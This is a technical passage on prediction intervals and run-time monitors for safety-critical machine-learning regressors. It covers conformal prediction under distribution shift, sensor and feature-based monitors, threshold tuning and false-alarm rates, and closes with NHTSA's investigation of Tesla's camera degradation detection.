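The counting step assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the ten examples is equally likely. Independent examples from one distribution satisfy this assumption, but after a shift the new error may be more likely to be the largest. If the shift doubles every error, the new error stays within 0.60 m only if it would have been at most 0.30 m without the shift, and 0.30 m is the sixth smallest calibration error. Coverage therefore drops from 80% to about 60%, while the width of the intervals stays the same.

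Exchangeability can also fail without any shift in conditions. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, predicted the remaining life of simulated aircraft engines with 95% intervals. Split conformal intervals covered 96% of readings from new engines when they were calibrated on engines that the model had not trained on. Coverage was 90% when the calibration readings were drawn at random, so that most engines contributed to both training and calibration. In the worst-covered band of remaining life, coverage fell from 90% to 78%. The randomly calibrated intervals were also about a quarter narrower, because readings from an engine in the training data are easier to predict. Consecutive camera frames from one taxiing run would cause the same problem if a developer split them at random between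 training and calibration.

### Coverage on shifted images

Gustafsson and colleagues tested prediction intervals on eight image datasets, six real (four of them medical) and two synthetic. Two extra variants of each synthetic dataset brought the total to twelve. They compared five ways of making intervals: plain conformal prediction, an ensemble of ordinary networks, a Gaussian-output network, an ensemble of Gaussian-output networks, and quantile regression. Five more methods added a rule for rejecting inputs. They adjusted each method's intervals to cover exactly 90% of the validation data, then measured coverage on the test data, averaged over five runs.

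| Quantity predicted | Change from training and validation to test | Coverage of the five methods |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cells (synthetic) | None | 90–91% |
| Number of cells (synthetic) | From 50–150 cells to 1–200 | 50–59% |
| Number of cells (synthetic) | Counts between 50 and 150 added | 64–71% |
| Angle of a chair (synthetic) | None | 90–91% |
| Angle of a chair (synthetic) | Angles at both extremes added | 61–66% |
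| Angle of a chair (synthetic) | Angles from the middle added | 66–75% |
| Wealth of an area, from satellite images | Other African countries | 82–87% |
| Volume of the left ventricle | From emptiest to fullest | 60–80% |
| Size of a brain tumour | Other scans, chosen at random | 87–89% |
| Size of a skin lesion | From Austria to Australia | 71–82% |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Other hospitals | 55–84% |
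| Area of buildings | From two American cities to rural Austria | 64–81% |

*Stated coverage is 90% throughout.*

The ensemble of Gaussian-output networks had the highest coverage in the first shifted cell-counting test, at 59%. Half the range from 1 to 200 was in the training data, so this overall figure understates how badly the ensemble failed on the new counts. If the test images are spread evenly over that range and coverage stayed at 90% on the familiar half, it was about 27% on the other half. The same calculation gives about 10% for the ensemble of ordinary networks.

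The heart-volume test is harsher than most real shifts, because Gustafsson and colleagues trained and calibrated on hearts at their emptiest and tested on hearts at their fullest. A developer who knew of such a change would recalibrate. The shift from Austrian to Australian skin clinics is more like an ordinary deployment, and the best method's intervals contained 82% of the true values in that test.

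Average interval width on familiar data was a poor predictor of coverage after a shift. On heart volume, the Gaussian ensemble's intervals averaged 40 mL on validation data and covered 80% of the test cases, while plain conformal intervals of 47 mL covered 60%. The ensemble's intervals can widen on unfamiliar images, whereas the conformal width is fixed. On cell nuclei, however, the ensemble's intervals were wider and covered 55%, compared with 84% for the conformal intervals. Gustafsson and colleagues have no explanation for this reversal. Across the real datasets, the two kinds of ensemble did best overall.

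### Rejecting unusual images

If a model fails mainly on unusual inputs, rejecting those inputs should restore coverage on the rest. Gustafsson and colleagues tested two measures of how unusual an image is, both based on the 512 features that the network computes from it. The first fits a mixture of four normal distributions to the features of the training images and rejects images with low density under that mixture. The second averages the distance to the ten nearest training images. They set each threshold to reject 5% of validation images.

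In the synthetic test with counts from 1 to 200, the density rule raised the Gaussian network's coverage from 54% to 89%. It accepted 54% of images, close to the half that was in the training range. The nearest-neighbour rule raised coverage to 86% and accepted 57% of images. Rejecting images by the network's own variance raised coverage only to 69%. In the synthetic test with a gap in the middle, that variance hardly rose, and the rule accepted 97% of images without improving coverage.

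On the real data the gains were small. For heart volume, the density rule rejected 29% of images but raised coverage only from 73% to 75%. These figures imply about 68% coverage on the rejected images, so most of them had intervals that contained the true value. The nearest-neighbour rule rejected 9% and raised coverage by less than a percentage point. On buildings, the nearest-neighbour rule lowered coverage from 70% to 65%, while the density rule raised it to 77%.

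Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need a better model of the input distribution than a simple fit to features. The heart-volume result also fits the explanation that an image can be unusual in ways that don't affect the error, and that the error can grow even when the image looks ordinary.

### Engineering data under graded shift

Lawal and colleagues ran a similar comparison of twelve methods, using 95% intervals and seven datasets of tabular engineering measurements. They tested each method with no shift, a soft shift and a hard shift. With no shift, the training and test data came from a random split. In the soft shift, both covered the same range, but the test data were concentrated at one end. In the hard shift, five datasets had test values beyond the training range, such as measurements from concrete older than 28 days or from a power plant during the hottest quarter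 of its hours. For the other two datasets, the hard shifts were a new fault in aircraft engines and a change from autumn to winter for a cheap air-quality sensor.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Worst group, soft shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% |
| Gaussian process, conformal | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| Ensemble of Gaussian-output networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
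| Quantile regression with boosted trees | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% |
| The same trees, conformal (CQR) | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| Plain split conformal, also with trees | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |

*Coverage of 95% intervals, averaged over seven datasets, for six of the methods in Lawal and colleagues' benchmark.*

The results confirm the main finding from images. Of the eleven methods that always give a finite interval, none averaged more than 75% coverage under hard shift. In both benchmarks, coverage generally fell furthest where the prediction error grew most. *SteelAgent* (2026) reports an even larger failure for steel, where 90% CQR intervals for tensile strength covered only 37.6% of cases from a data source left out of training and calibration.

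Gustafsson and colleagues calibrated all their intervals on validation data, and all of them worked on the unshifted test data. In the engineering benchmark, Lawal and colleagues left some methods uncalibrated, and the boosted trees covered 81% instead of 95% even without a shift. Adding a conformal step to the same kind of trees corrected this, but under hard shift it raised coverage only from 48% to 56%.

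The advantage of ensembles also disappeared. Lawal and colleagues found no consistent ranking of methods under hard shift, though seven datasets are too few to rule one out. The type of shift had a larger effect than the choice of method. Average coverage was 46% on the five datasets that required extrapolation and 81% on the other two, the engine fault and the winter sensor.

Their benchmark also shows why intervals fail. Beyond the training range, tree models' predictions stay constant, and so do their intervals. For buildings with more glazing than any in the training data, two tree methods predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m², the value they had learned at the edge of the range, while the true average was 25.4. Coverage for the tree methods was between 2% and 4%. Conformal calibration couldn't help, because it widened the intervals by an amount measured where the predictions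 were accurate.

Gaussian processes widen their intervals away from the data, but the kernel determines by how much. On a ship-turbine dataset, one kernel gave 100% coverage with intervals twice as wide as the entire range of targets. Other kernels, chosen by validation on the training data, lowered coverage to 80%. On the glazing data, the change of kernel raised coverage from 8% to 48%. Across all the methods that Lawal and colleagues tuned, improvements on validation data did not predict improvements under hard shift.

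The ensemble's fault may be easier to correct. Its intervals were too narrow overall, but they were usually wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. A larger scale factor might therefore restore much of the coverage, although nobody has shown that a developer can find the right factor without true values from the new conditions.

### Weighted conformal prediction

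Weighted conformal prediction corrects for covariate shift by giving each calibration error the importance weight $w(x)$, the density of its input in use divided by its density in training. The error of the new input is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite and gives it the weight $w_*$ of that input. The interval is $f(x)\pm q$, where $q$ is the smallest value that satisfies

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,e_i\le q}w_i}{\sum_i w_i+w_*}\ge1-\alpha,$$

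and $e_i$ and $w_i$ are the calibration errors and their weights. With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

In the example with nine errors, suppose that the two largest, 0.60 and 1.10 m, came from images at dusk. If dusk becomes three times as common relative to daylight, the dusk errors get a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1. A new image at dusk also has a weight of 3, so the total weight is $7+6+3=16$, and 80% of that is 12.8. The errors up to 0.60 m have a combined weight of only 10, so $q$ rises to 1.10 m. If dusk becomes four times as common, the total is 19 and the threshold is 15.2, but all nine calibration errors have a combined weight of only 15. The interval is therefore infinite, which amounts to rejecting the input.

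The guarantee is again average coverage of at least $1-\alpha$, but over the inputs in use. It assumes that the weights are correct, that the calibration data cover every condition in use, and that the relation between input and target is unchanged. A sensor offset breaks the last assumption. How much the intervals widen depends on the weights. For a 95% interval to be finite, the calibration weights must add up to at least 19 times the weight of the new input.

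In Lawal and colleagues' benchmark, the weights came from a classifier trained to distinguish training inputs from inputs seen in use, which requires a batch of inputs from the new conditions but no true values. On the six datasets other than the aircraft engines, weighting raised the average coverage of CQR under soft shift from 91% to 95%, and coverage in the worst group from 83% to 92%. These gains apply only to inputs with a finite interval. At most 1% of intervals were infinite when the effective sample size was above 120, but 54% were infinite at an effective sample size of 12, and 76% at 7. Exact weights gave slightly more infinite intervals than estimated weights did, so the cause was a shortage of relevant calibration data, not errors in the weights.

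Under extrapolation, the method gave no finite interval for 98% of inputs on average. This is the right result when the calibration data contain no information about the new region, and it is a clearer warning than the density rule gave on heart images. However, the comparison favours the engineering data, because those models received the changed quantity, such as age or temperature, directly as an input. On concrete, about eight cases per run still received a finite interval, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

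For the winter sensor, 32% of inputs got a finite interval, and 95% of those intervals contained the true value. For the engine fault, the figures were 63% and 97%. No theory guarantees these results, because the relation between readings and targets had changed, and weights calculated from inputs alone cannot correct for that.

### Adaptive conformal inference

If true values arrive after each prediction, a developer can adjust the intervals without knowing what kind of shift has occurred. Adaptive conformal inference, which Lawal and colleagues credit to Gibbs and Candès, replaces the fixed miss rate $\alpha$ in the conformal formula with a working value $\alpha_t$ and updates it at every step:

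$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{miss}_t).$$

Here $\mathrm{miss}_t$ is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the step size. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.005. Three misses in a row take $\alpha_t$ from 0.10 to −0.035. A value of zero or less requires an infinite interval, so the next eight intervals are infinite.

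Adding up the updates over $T$ predictions gives the guarantee:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{miss}_t-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The working value cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. A value below 0 gives an infinite interval, which never misses, and a value above 1 gives an empty interval, which always misses, so in either case the next update moves the value back toward the range. The right-hand side therefore shrinks as $T$ grows. With the numbers above and a starting value of 0.1, it is at most $19/T$, so after 1,900 predictions the observed miss rate is between 9% and 11%, whatever the shift.

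That guarantee covers the average over time, but as Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Environments Shift*, it doesn't ensure safety at any particular moment. An aircraft could get intervals that miss the true value throughout a 20-second patch of fog, then very wide ones for minutes afterwards, and the average coverage would still be right. A larger $\gamma$ shortens the run of misses but makes the widths more erratic.

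The method also requires the true values, and virtual sensors are often used because nothing on board can measure those values. It suits forecasts, whose outcomes later become known, and sensors with regular reference measurements. In one run on the winter air-quality data, CQR intervals covered 86% to 93% of the true values in each month from December to March, and Gaussian-process intervals covered 69% to 74%. Lawal and colleagues suggest this dataset as a test of how few reference measurements an adaptive method would need.

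### Robust conformal prediction

Robust conformal prediction requires an upper bound $r$ on the distance between the error distributions in calibration and in use, but no weights or true values in use. Rahaman and colleagues describe the result as the ordinary conformal value plus a correction that grows with $r$. Coverage is then at least $1-\alpha$ for every shift within the bound.

The correction depends on how the developer measures distance. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If it is at most $r$, coverage can fall by at most $r$, so calibrating for $1-\alpha+r$ is enough. In the example with nine errors, a target of 80% and an $r$ of 0.1 require calibrating for 90%, which widens the interval from ±0.60 m to ±1.10 m. If $r$ is at least $\alpha$, the interval is infinite. Split conformal intervals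 lost 48 percentage points of coverage on average under Lawal and colleagues' hard shift, so the total variation distance averaged at least 0.48, far above the 0.05 at which a 95% interval becomes infinite.

A bound on how far each error can grow is often easier to use. If a sensor offset can add at most 0.3 m to the error, adding 0.3 m to $q$ preserves the guarantee, and a ±0.60 m interval becomes ±0.90 m. The developer still has to justify the 0.3 m from knowledge of the sensor, since it can't be estimated from calibration data collected with a working sensor.

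Rahaman and colleagues reduce the extra width by conditioning on something the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce synthetic trajectories of the surrounding traffic for each value, and calibrate on those that match the current value. The bound $r$ then only has to cover the difference between the synthetic and real trajectories. In their simulations, a planner with fixed calibration data had more safety violations than one calibrated this way.

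They also address the problem that made the guarantee for the model car in the corridor almost useless over a whole run. They score each run by its largest scaled error over all times, prediction steps and surrounding vehicles, rather than calibrating each moment separately. One conformal guarantee then covers the entire run. The method needs whole runs as calibration examples, and every interval has to be wide enough for the worst moment.

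### Average coverage and dangerous cases

Conformal methods are useful because they turn an unreliable estimate of uncertainty into one with a known average miss rate, for any model and with little extra work. In Lawal and colleagues' benchmark, the intervals from every conformal method covered at least 94.6% of the true values on every dataset when there was no shift.

The main objection is that average coverage can hide complete failure in a rare condition. If 95% of images show daylight and 5% show dusk, intervals that cover 94.7% of daylight cases and none at dusk still cover 90% overall. The measured gaps are smaller. Under soft shift, most methods covered 5 to 10 percentage points less in their worst group than on average. In three datasets, that group was the part of the test data furthest from the training data. Even without a shift, CQR intervals for the engines covered 95% overall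 but 85% in the worst band of remaining life. Gustafsson and colleagues warn that a formal guarantee can create a false sense of security for this kind of model.

The objection also applies to methods other than conformal prediction. The network ensemble, which had no conformal step, covered 91% on average and 81% in its worst group under soft shift. Giving up calibration would therefore remove a useful guarantee without solving the problem. Conformal prediction can partly address the problem by calibrating separately for each important condition. With nine calibration images from dusk, the 80% guarantee holds for dusk on its own.

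Separate calibration works only for conditions that the developer has identified and collected data for. Dusk is an obvious condition to include, but the aircraft's own shadow is easy to overlook. Lawal and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage at every individual input from a finite sample, so the developer has to choose groups of inputs. For a safety-critical regressor, that choice should be based on an analysis of how the system can fail, and coverage in the worst group is more informative than average coverage.

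Coverage also counts a miss of a centimetre and a miss of ten metres equally. *SteelAgent* notes that a 90% interval doesn't give the probability that a particular batch of steel exceeds a required minimum strength. Calculating that probability requires an assumption about the shape of the error distribution. If the prediction is 520 MPa, the interval is ±33 MPa and the minimum is 500 MPa, normally distributed errors would give a probability of 84%, but a skewed distribution with the same interval could give a very different one.

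A developer can use a conformal interval to bound how often a regressor's error exceeds a stated limit. If the interval extends less than the limit on both sides of the prediction, the error can exceed the limit only when the true value falls outside the interval. But a 90% interval allows such misses in up to 10% of cases, and guaranteeing a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 with a finite interval requires at least 9,999 calibration examples, all exchangeable with the cases in use.

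## Checking individual inputs at run time

A run-time monitor checks during operation whether the system can rely on an input or a prediction. A prediction interval can serve as a monitor if it widens on bad inputs, but a sensor offset may leave its width unchanged. Other monitors use the sensor readings, the relations between sensors, or values inside the network. Most calculate a score for each input and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

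### Checks on a single sensor

The simplest checks compare a reading $x_t$ with fixed limits or with the readings just before it.

| Check | Alarm if | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | $x_t<x_{\min}$ or $x_t>x_{\max}$ | Impossible values, such as a full-scale reading from a cut wire | Any wrong value within the limits |
| Rate of change | $\lvert x_t-x_{t-1}\rvert>r_{\max}\,\Delta t+c$ | Large spikes and sudden offsets | Drift, most gain errors, stuck readings |
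| Stuck value | Highest minus lowest of the last $n$ readings is below $\delta$ | Frozen readings | Any fault that leaves the usual noise in place |

In the rate check, $r_{\max}$ is the fastest physically possible change and $c$ is an allowance for noise. Suppose a temperature can change by at most 2 °C per second, and a sensor with a noise spread of 0.1 °C reads it ten times a second. The true change between readings is at most 0.2 °C, and the noise in the difference has a spread of 0.14 °C. Setting $c$ to four times that spread puts the limit at 0.77 °C. A sudden offset of 2 °C then triggers the check only when it appears, because later readings differ by normal amounts. Unless the system keeps the alarm active, it will accept every wrong reading after the first.

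The stuck-value check can raise false alarms on a coarse sensor. If a healthy sensor reports whole degrees and each reading has an even chance of matching the one before, about one in every 512 ten-reading windows is flat. At ten readings a second, that causes slightly more than one false alarm a minute. A longer window reduces these alarms but keeps a frozen reading in use for longer.

These checks work best when each input has a physical meaning. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) give the example of a mobile robot that compares its braking distance with the laser-measured distance to an obstacle. It is much harder to write a similar rule for raw camera pixels, since almost any value of a single pixel is legitimate. Developers can instead apply range checks to summaries of the whole image, such as brightness. Ferreira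 and colleagues also distinguish failed sensors from changed external conditions, such as snow or night. A backup camera helps when the main one fails, but changed external conditions will usually affect both.

### Comparisons between sensors or with a physical model

If two sensors $a$ and $b$ measure the same quantity with independent noise, a monitor can divide their difference, called the residual, by its expected spread:

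$$z=\frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}.$$

With normally distributed noise and no fault, $z$ exceeds 3 in only 0.27% of comparisons. If each sensor has a noise spread of 0.1, a threshold of 3 corresponds to a difference of 0.42 between the readings. An offset of 0.3 on sensor $a$ then raises an alarm in only 19% of comparisons. That offset causes an error of 0.15 in the average of the two readings but 1.5 in the earlier model, $5a-4b$. A developer should therefore set the threshold based on both the noise and the sensor error that the regressor can tolerate.

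The comparison misses faults that affect both sensors in the same way. If engine heat raises one reading by 1 and the other by 1.25, they differ by only 0.25, or 1.8 times the expected spread. Two readings also aren't enough to identify the faulty sensor. A third sensor lets the system use the median, which stays close to the true value if any one sensor fails.

A physical model can take the place of the second sensor. For the taxiing aircraft, the previous estimates of offset and heading predict the next offset:

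$$\tilde p_t=\hat p_{t-1}+5\,\Delta t\,\sin\hat\theta_{t-1}.$$

At a heading error of 2°, the aircraft moves sideways by less than 2 cm in a tenth of a second. If the network suddenly tracks a painted marking instead of the centreline and its estimate jumps by 2 m, the residual is also about 2 m. A monitor that checks several quantities together can use the score $r^\top S^{-1}r$, where $r$ is the list of residuals and $S$ is their expected covariance. For two Gaussian residuals, this score exceeds 9.21 in 1% of normal cases.

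A check that compares the new estimate with a prediction can't detect a constant error of 0.8 m in the estimated offset, because the error is present in both and cancels. To detect it, the monitor needs a reference that doesn't depend on the regressor, such as a satellite position, but many virtual sensors have no such reference.

### Reconstruction error and feature distance

A developer can also train a monitor to recognise inputs like those in the training data. An autoencoder is a network with two parts: an encoder $h$, which compresses the input to fewer numbers, and a decoder $g$, which reconstructs the input from them. Training makes the reconstruction error

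$$s(x)=\lVert x-g(h(x))\rVert^2$$

small on normal inputs, so a large error suggests an unusual one. Suppose the input is a pair of sensors that normally agree. The encoder can compress the readings to their average $m$, and the decoder can output $(m,m)$. The reconstruction error is then $(a-b)^2/2$, so the autoencoder has learned the comparison between redundant sensors. It has the same weakness, because adding 0.3 to both readings leaves the error unchanged. A pair of equal readings far outside the training range also has an error of zero.

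Distance-based monitors usually work with features, which are the values that an input produces in one of the regressor's own layers. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of an input, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the features of the training data. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$d_M^2(x)=(\phi(x)-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu).$$

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the mean relative to the data's spread in each direction. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points $(2,2)$ and $(2,-2)$ are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9. The second is larger because the two features rarely move in opposite directions.

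For classifiers, developers often fit a separate mean to each class. A regressor has no classes, and a single mean and covariance can describe its features badly. If the training features form a ring, for example, the empty centre has a Mahalanobis distance of zero. The nearest-neighbour distance, which Gustafsson and colleagues also tested, avoids this problem. If $N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ closest training examples, it is

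$$d_k(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i\in N_k(x)}\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert.$$

In return, the monitor has to store the training features and search them for every input.

### Changes that the network has learned to ignore

Feature distances can only detect input changes that alter the features. In the simplest case, each feature is a weighted sum of the inputs, $\phi(x)=Wx$. If the input changes by $\delta$ and $W\delta=0$, the features stay the same, and so do the prediction and every distance calculated from the features.

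This is harmless if the true target also stays the same. But suppose the target is $y=q+0.1\,(T-20)$, where $T$ is the air temperature in °C, and every training example comes from a test bench at 20 °C. A network can fit these data perfectly with $f=q$, ignoring the temperature. At 35 °C its prediction is too low by 1.5, but its features are the same as at 20 °C, so a feature-space monitor can't detect the error. A range check on the temperature input would raise an alarm, so the monitor can't replace the simpler checks.

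### Why a slow drift passes

If a sensor is read ten times a second, a drift of 0.01 units per hour adds only about 0.0000003 units between readings, which is too little for the rate check to detect. The readings still show their usual noise and may stay within the permitted range for months. A learned monitor may also miss the drift, because a drifted reading looks like a normal reading from a slightly warmer day.

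A physical model can also follow a sensor's drift, because many such models correct themselves after each reading by moving a fraction $K$ of the way towards it. If the sensor drifts by $d$ per reading, the residual (the difference between the reading and the model's prediction) settles at $d/K$. With $K=0.1$ and a drift of about 0.0000003 units per reading, the residual is about 0.000003 units, far smaller than the noise spread of 0.1.

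Only a comparison with something that doesn't drift in the same way will eventually reveal the fault. In the two-sensor check above, the drift reaches the threshold of 0.42 after about 42 hours, though noise will trigger some alarms earlier. By then the model $5a-4b$ is wrong by 2.1 units. If both sensors age at the same rate, the check never detects the drift. Tests that combine many inputs can detect much smaller changes.

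### Unusual inputs or wrong predictions

Reconstruction error and feature distance both measure how unusual an input is. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that developers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions, not by whether it detects unusual inputs. The same methods can serve either goal, but the tests for choosing the best monitor differ.

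Part of their argument is that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. When they brightened an image classifier's test images in steps, its accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. After the first step, the images already differ from the training data, but the classifier is still right about most of them. Detecting unusual inputs is also different from detecting wrong predictions, since a model can be right about an unusual input and wrong about an ordinary one.

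To measure the conflict, Guérin and colleagues combined each of three standard image datasets with nine kinds of unusual images, which gave 27 test sets. The unusual images showed new classes of object, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained small changes designed to fool the network. The researchers tested two network designs on each set and simulated a perfect detector of unusual images using the known labels. Even with new classes, where every prediction on the unusual images is wrong, this detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors. With the other unusual images, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many correct predictions.

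That percentage depends on the mix of images and on the classifier's accuracy. If a classifier is wrong on 6% of familiar images and the test set contains equal numbers of familiar images and new classes, a perfect detector of new classes catches 94% of the errors. If the classifier is wrong on 27% of familiar images, the same detector catches only 79%. The experiment's miss rate therefore doesn't apply to other systems, but the experiment does show that detecting every unusual input isn't enough to catch every error.

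Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch wrong predictions or unusual inputs. Outside-the-Box, which rejects inputs whose features fall outside the smallest boxes containing the training features, caught the largest share of wrong predictions but not of unusual inputs. Fitting the boxes without misclassified training images raised the average share of wrong predictions caught from 75% to 77%, with little change in precision (the share of rejected predictions that were wrong).

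Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, using a simulated control system in which a small network pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole on it upright. A run fails if the pole tilts by more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. They changed gravity and the pole's length and mass, and ran 100 simulations of up to 20 time steps for each setting. In many settings, the system's movements became very unlikely judged against the training simulations, but it stayed well within its safety limits. On average, the controller coped with changes in the pole's mass but did worse as gravity increased and for some pole lengths.

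Lin, Dutta and colleagues propose predicting the system's future path and raising an alarm if that path breaks a safety limit. However, their method assumes that the monitor receives the system's state without error. That assumption fails when a learned regressor estimates the state from a faulty sensor, so the method can't replace a check on the regressor.

Flagging unusual inputs is still useful because a developer can measure how well a monitor catches errors only in conditions where true values are available. In an untested condition, the past accuracy of the regressor and its monitor is weak evidence of how either will perform, so rejecting the input is the cautious choice. This matters less for the cart, where a simulator can produce any condition, than for an aircraft in unfamiliar weather.

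### Exceedances as the event to detect

Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the inputs on which its prediction is correct. A regressor's output is almost never exactly correct, so the definition needs a tolerance. With a safety limit $\ell$ on the error, the scope becomes

$$\mathcal D_f=\{x:\ |f(x)-y|\le\ell\},$$

and the event to detect is an exceedance, $|f(x)-y|>\ell$. The right monitor then depends on the requirement. An error of 0.8 m is an exceedance if the limit is 0.5 m but not if it is 1.5 m, so the same alarm can be correct in one system and false in another.

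Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs can miss many large errors and reject many acceptable predictions. Suppose 500 of 10,000 inputs are unusual, and the error exceeds the limit on 100 of these and on 95 of the other 9,500. The detector catches 100 of the 195 exceedances, or 51%, and rejects 400 acceptable predictions. Gustafsson and colleagues found that rejecting unusual inputs barely improved coverage on heart images, which suggests that a mismatch between unusual inputs and large errors can also occur in real regression tasks.

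The advice on training data also applies to regression. A developer fitting a monitor can leave out training examples on which the regressor's error exceeds the limit, so that the monitor doesn't treat their features as normal. Guérin and colleagues tested this only on classifiers, and it may help less in regression, where nearly identical inputs can produce errors just above and just below the limit.

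### Three monitors for landing aircraft

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of monitor together on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Drawing a box around the runway is regression, since the box's edges are numbers, but the network must also decide whether a runway is present. The output for an image counted as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew an incorrect box. A box was correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two covered.

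The network was trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operational design domain, for example no more than 3 nautical miles from the runway and with a roll angle of at most 10°. In operation, these values would come from other sensors. The second monitor checked whether each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges were within the ranges seen in the training images. The third compared the values in the network's last layer with boxes fitted to the last-layer values from correct detections in training.

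| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong and accepted | Right but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Network features | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

*Shares of all 2,212 test images in Dario and colleagues' first experiment.*

Together, the monitors rejected 41% of all images and 48% of the wrong predictions. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have removed about 41% of the wrong predictions. The error rate fell only from 20.2% on all images to 17.7% on the accepted ones. The feature monitor was the most selective, since the network was wrong on 38% of the images that monitor rejected, compared with 22% for each of the other two. This comparison somewhat undervalues the operating-conditions monitor, which is meant to enforce the stated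 conditions whether or not the network would fail outside them.

The monitors' ranking changed when Dario and colleagues corrupted the test images with brightness changes, fog, two kinds of blur and random noise. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The image-property monitor rejected every image, while the feature monitor rejected only 6% of those the network got wrong. The feature monitor examines only the boxes that the network draws, so it may have had nothing to check when noise hid the runway completely. A feature monitor might do better on a regressor, because a regressor always outputs a number.

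The image-property monitor also rejected many correct predictions. Under the mildest noise, the network was still right on 68% of images, but the monitor rejected almost all of them. A medium level of frosted blur made 38.6% of the predictions wrong, and the two monitors together rejected fewer than a third of those. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good predictions for use in a safety-critical system.

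### Choosing a threshold

A monitor that gives higher scores to most bad inputs still needs a threshold, and the data used to choose that threshold affect how well the monitor works. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested 24 monitors for image classifiers against nine threats, such as blur, new classes and deliberate attacks. They chose each threshold in four ways, using normal images alone or adding the threat the monitor would later face, the other eight threats, or all nine.

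Thresholds worked best when the developer could tune them on examples of the actual threat. Without those examples, tuning on normal images alone worked as well as or better than tuning on normal images plus the other eight threats, when each option used its better tuning criterion. Dang and colleagues explain that unrelated threats spread out the scores of both correct and wrong predictions, which moves the threshold away from the best value for any particular threat. Published results that use the same kind of corruption for tuning and testing therefore probably overstate how well a monitor will handle an unexpected fault.

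The criterion used to tune the threshold also matters. Tuning with F1, a common measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct, led to a threshold that rejected every input in 116 of 864 experiments. Dang and colleagues got better results from the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions accepted. It also balanced these two shares better than the usual rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions, although that rule rejected fewer correct predictions.

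### False alarms per hour

A system that takes ten inputs a second processes 36,000 an hour, so a threshold that rejects 5% of normal inputs causes about 1,800 false alarms an hour. If exceedances occur once in 10,000 inputs and the monitor catches 90% of them, it raises only about three correct alarms an hour. To limit false alarms to one in 1,000 hours, the monitor could reject no more than one normal input in 36 million.

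Requiring several alarms in a row reduces this number sharply if the alarms are independent. The chance that three given inputs all trigger false alarms is then $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000. But successive camera frames are nearly identical, and a shadow that triggers an alarm on one frame will probably trigger one on the next. If 5% of normal inputs still trigger an alarm, but the input after each false alarm has a 90% chance of triggering another, false alarms come in runs of ten on average.

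| Alarms required in a row | False warnings per hour, independent inputs | False warnings per hour, correlated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,710 | 180 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 146 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 118 |

*An unbroken run of alarms counts as one warning.*

With correlated inputs, reducing the warnings to about four an hour takes 37 alarms in a row, or 3.7 seconds.

The rule also delays correct warnings and can prevent them, since a single spike never produces three alarms in a row. If a monitor flags 80% of bad inputs independently, three alarms in a row take about half a second on average. For the offset of 0.3 in the two-sensor example, where only 19% of comparisons raise an alarm, the average wait is about 18 seconds. During that time the model $5a-4b$ is wrong by 1.5 units on average.

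### Tesla's degradation detection

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating a monitor of this kind used in ordinary traffic by Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars' sensing in mid-2021, it introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' performance has degraded. NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation in October 2024, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026.

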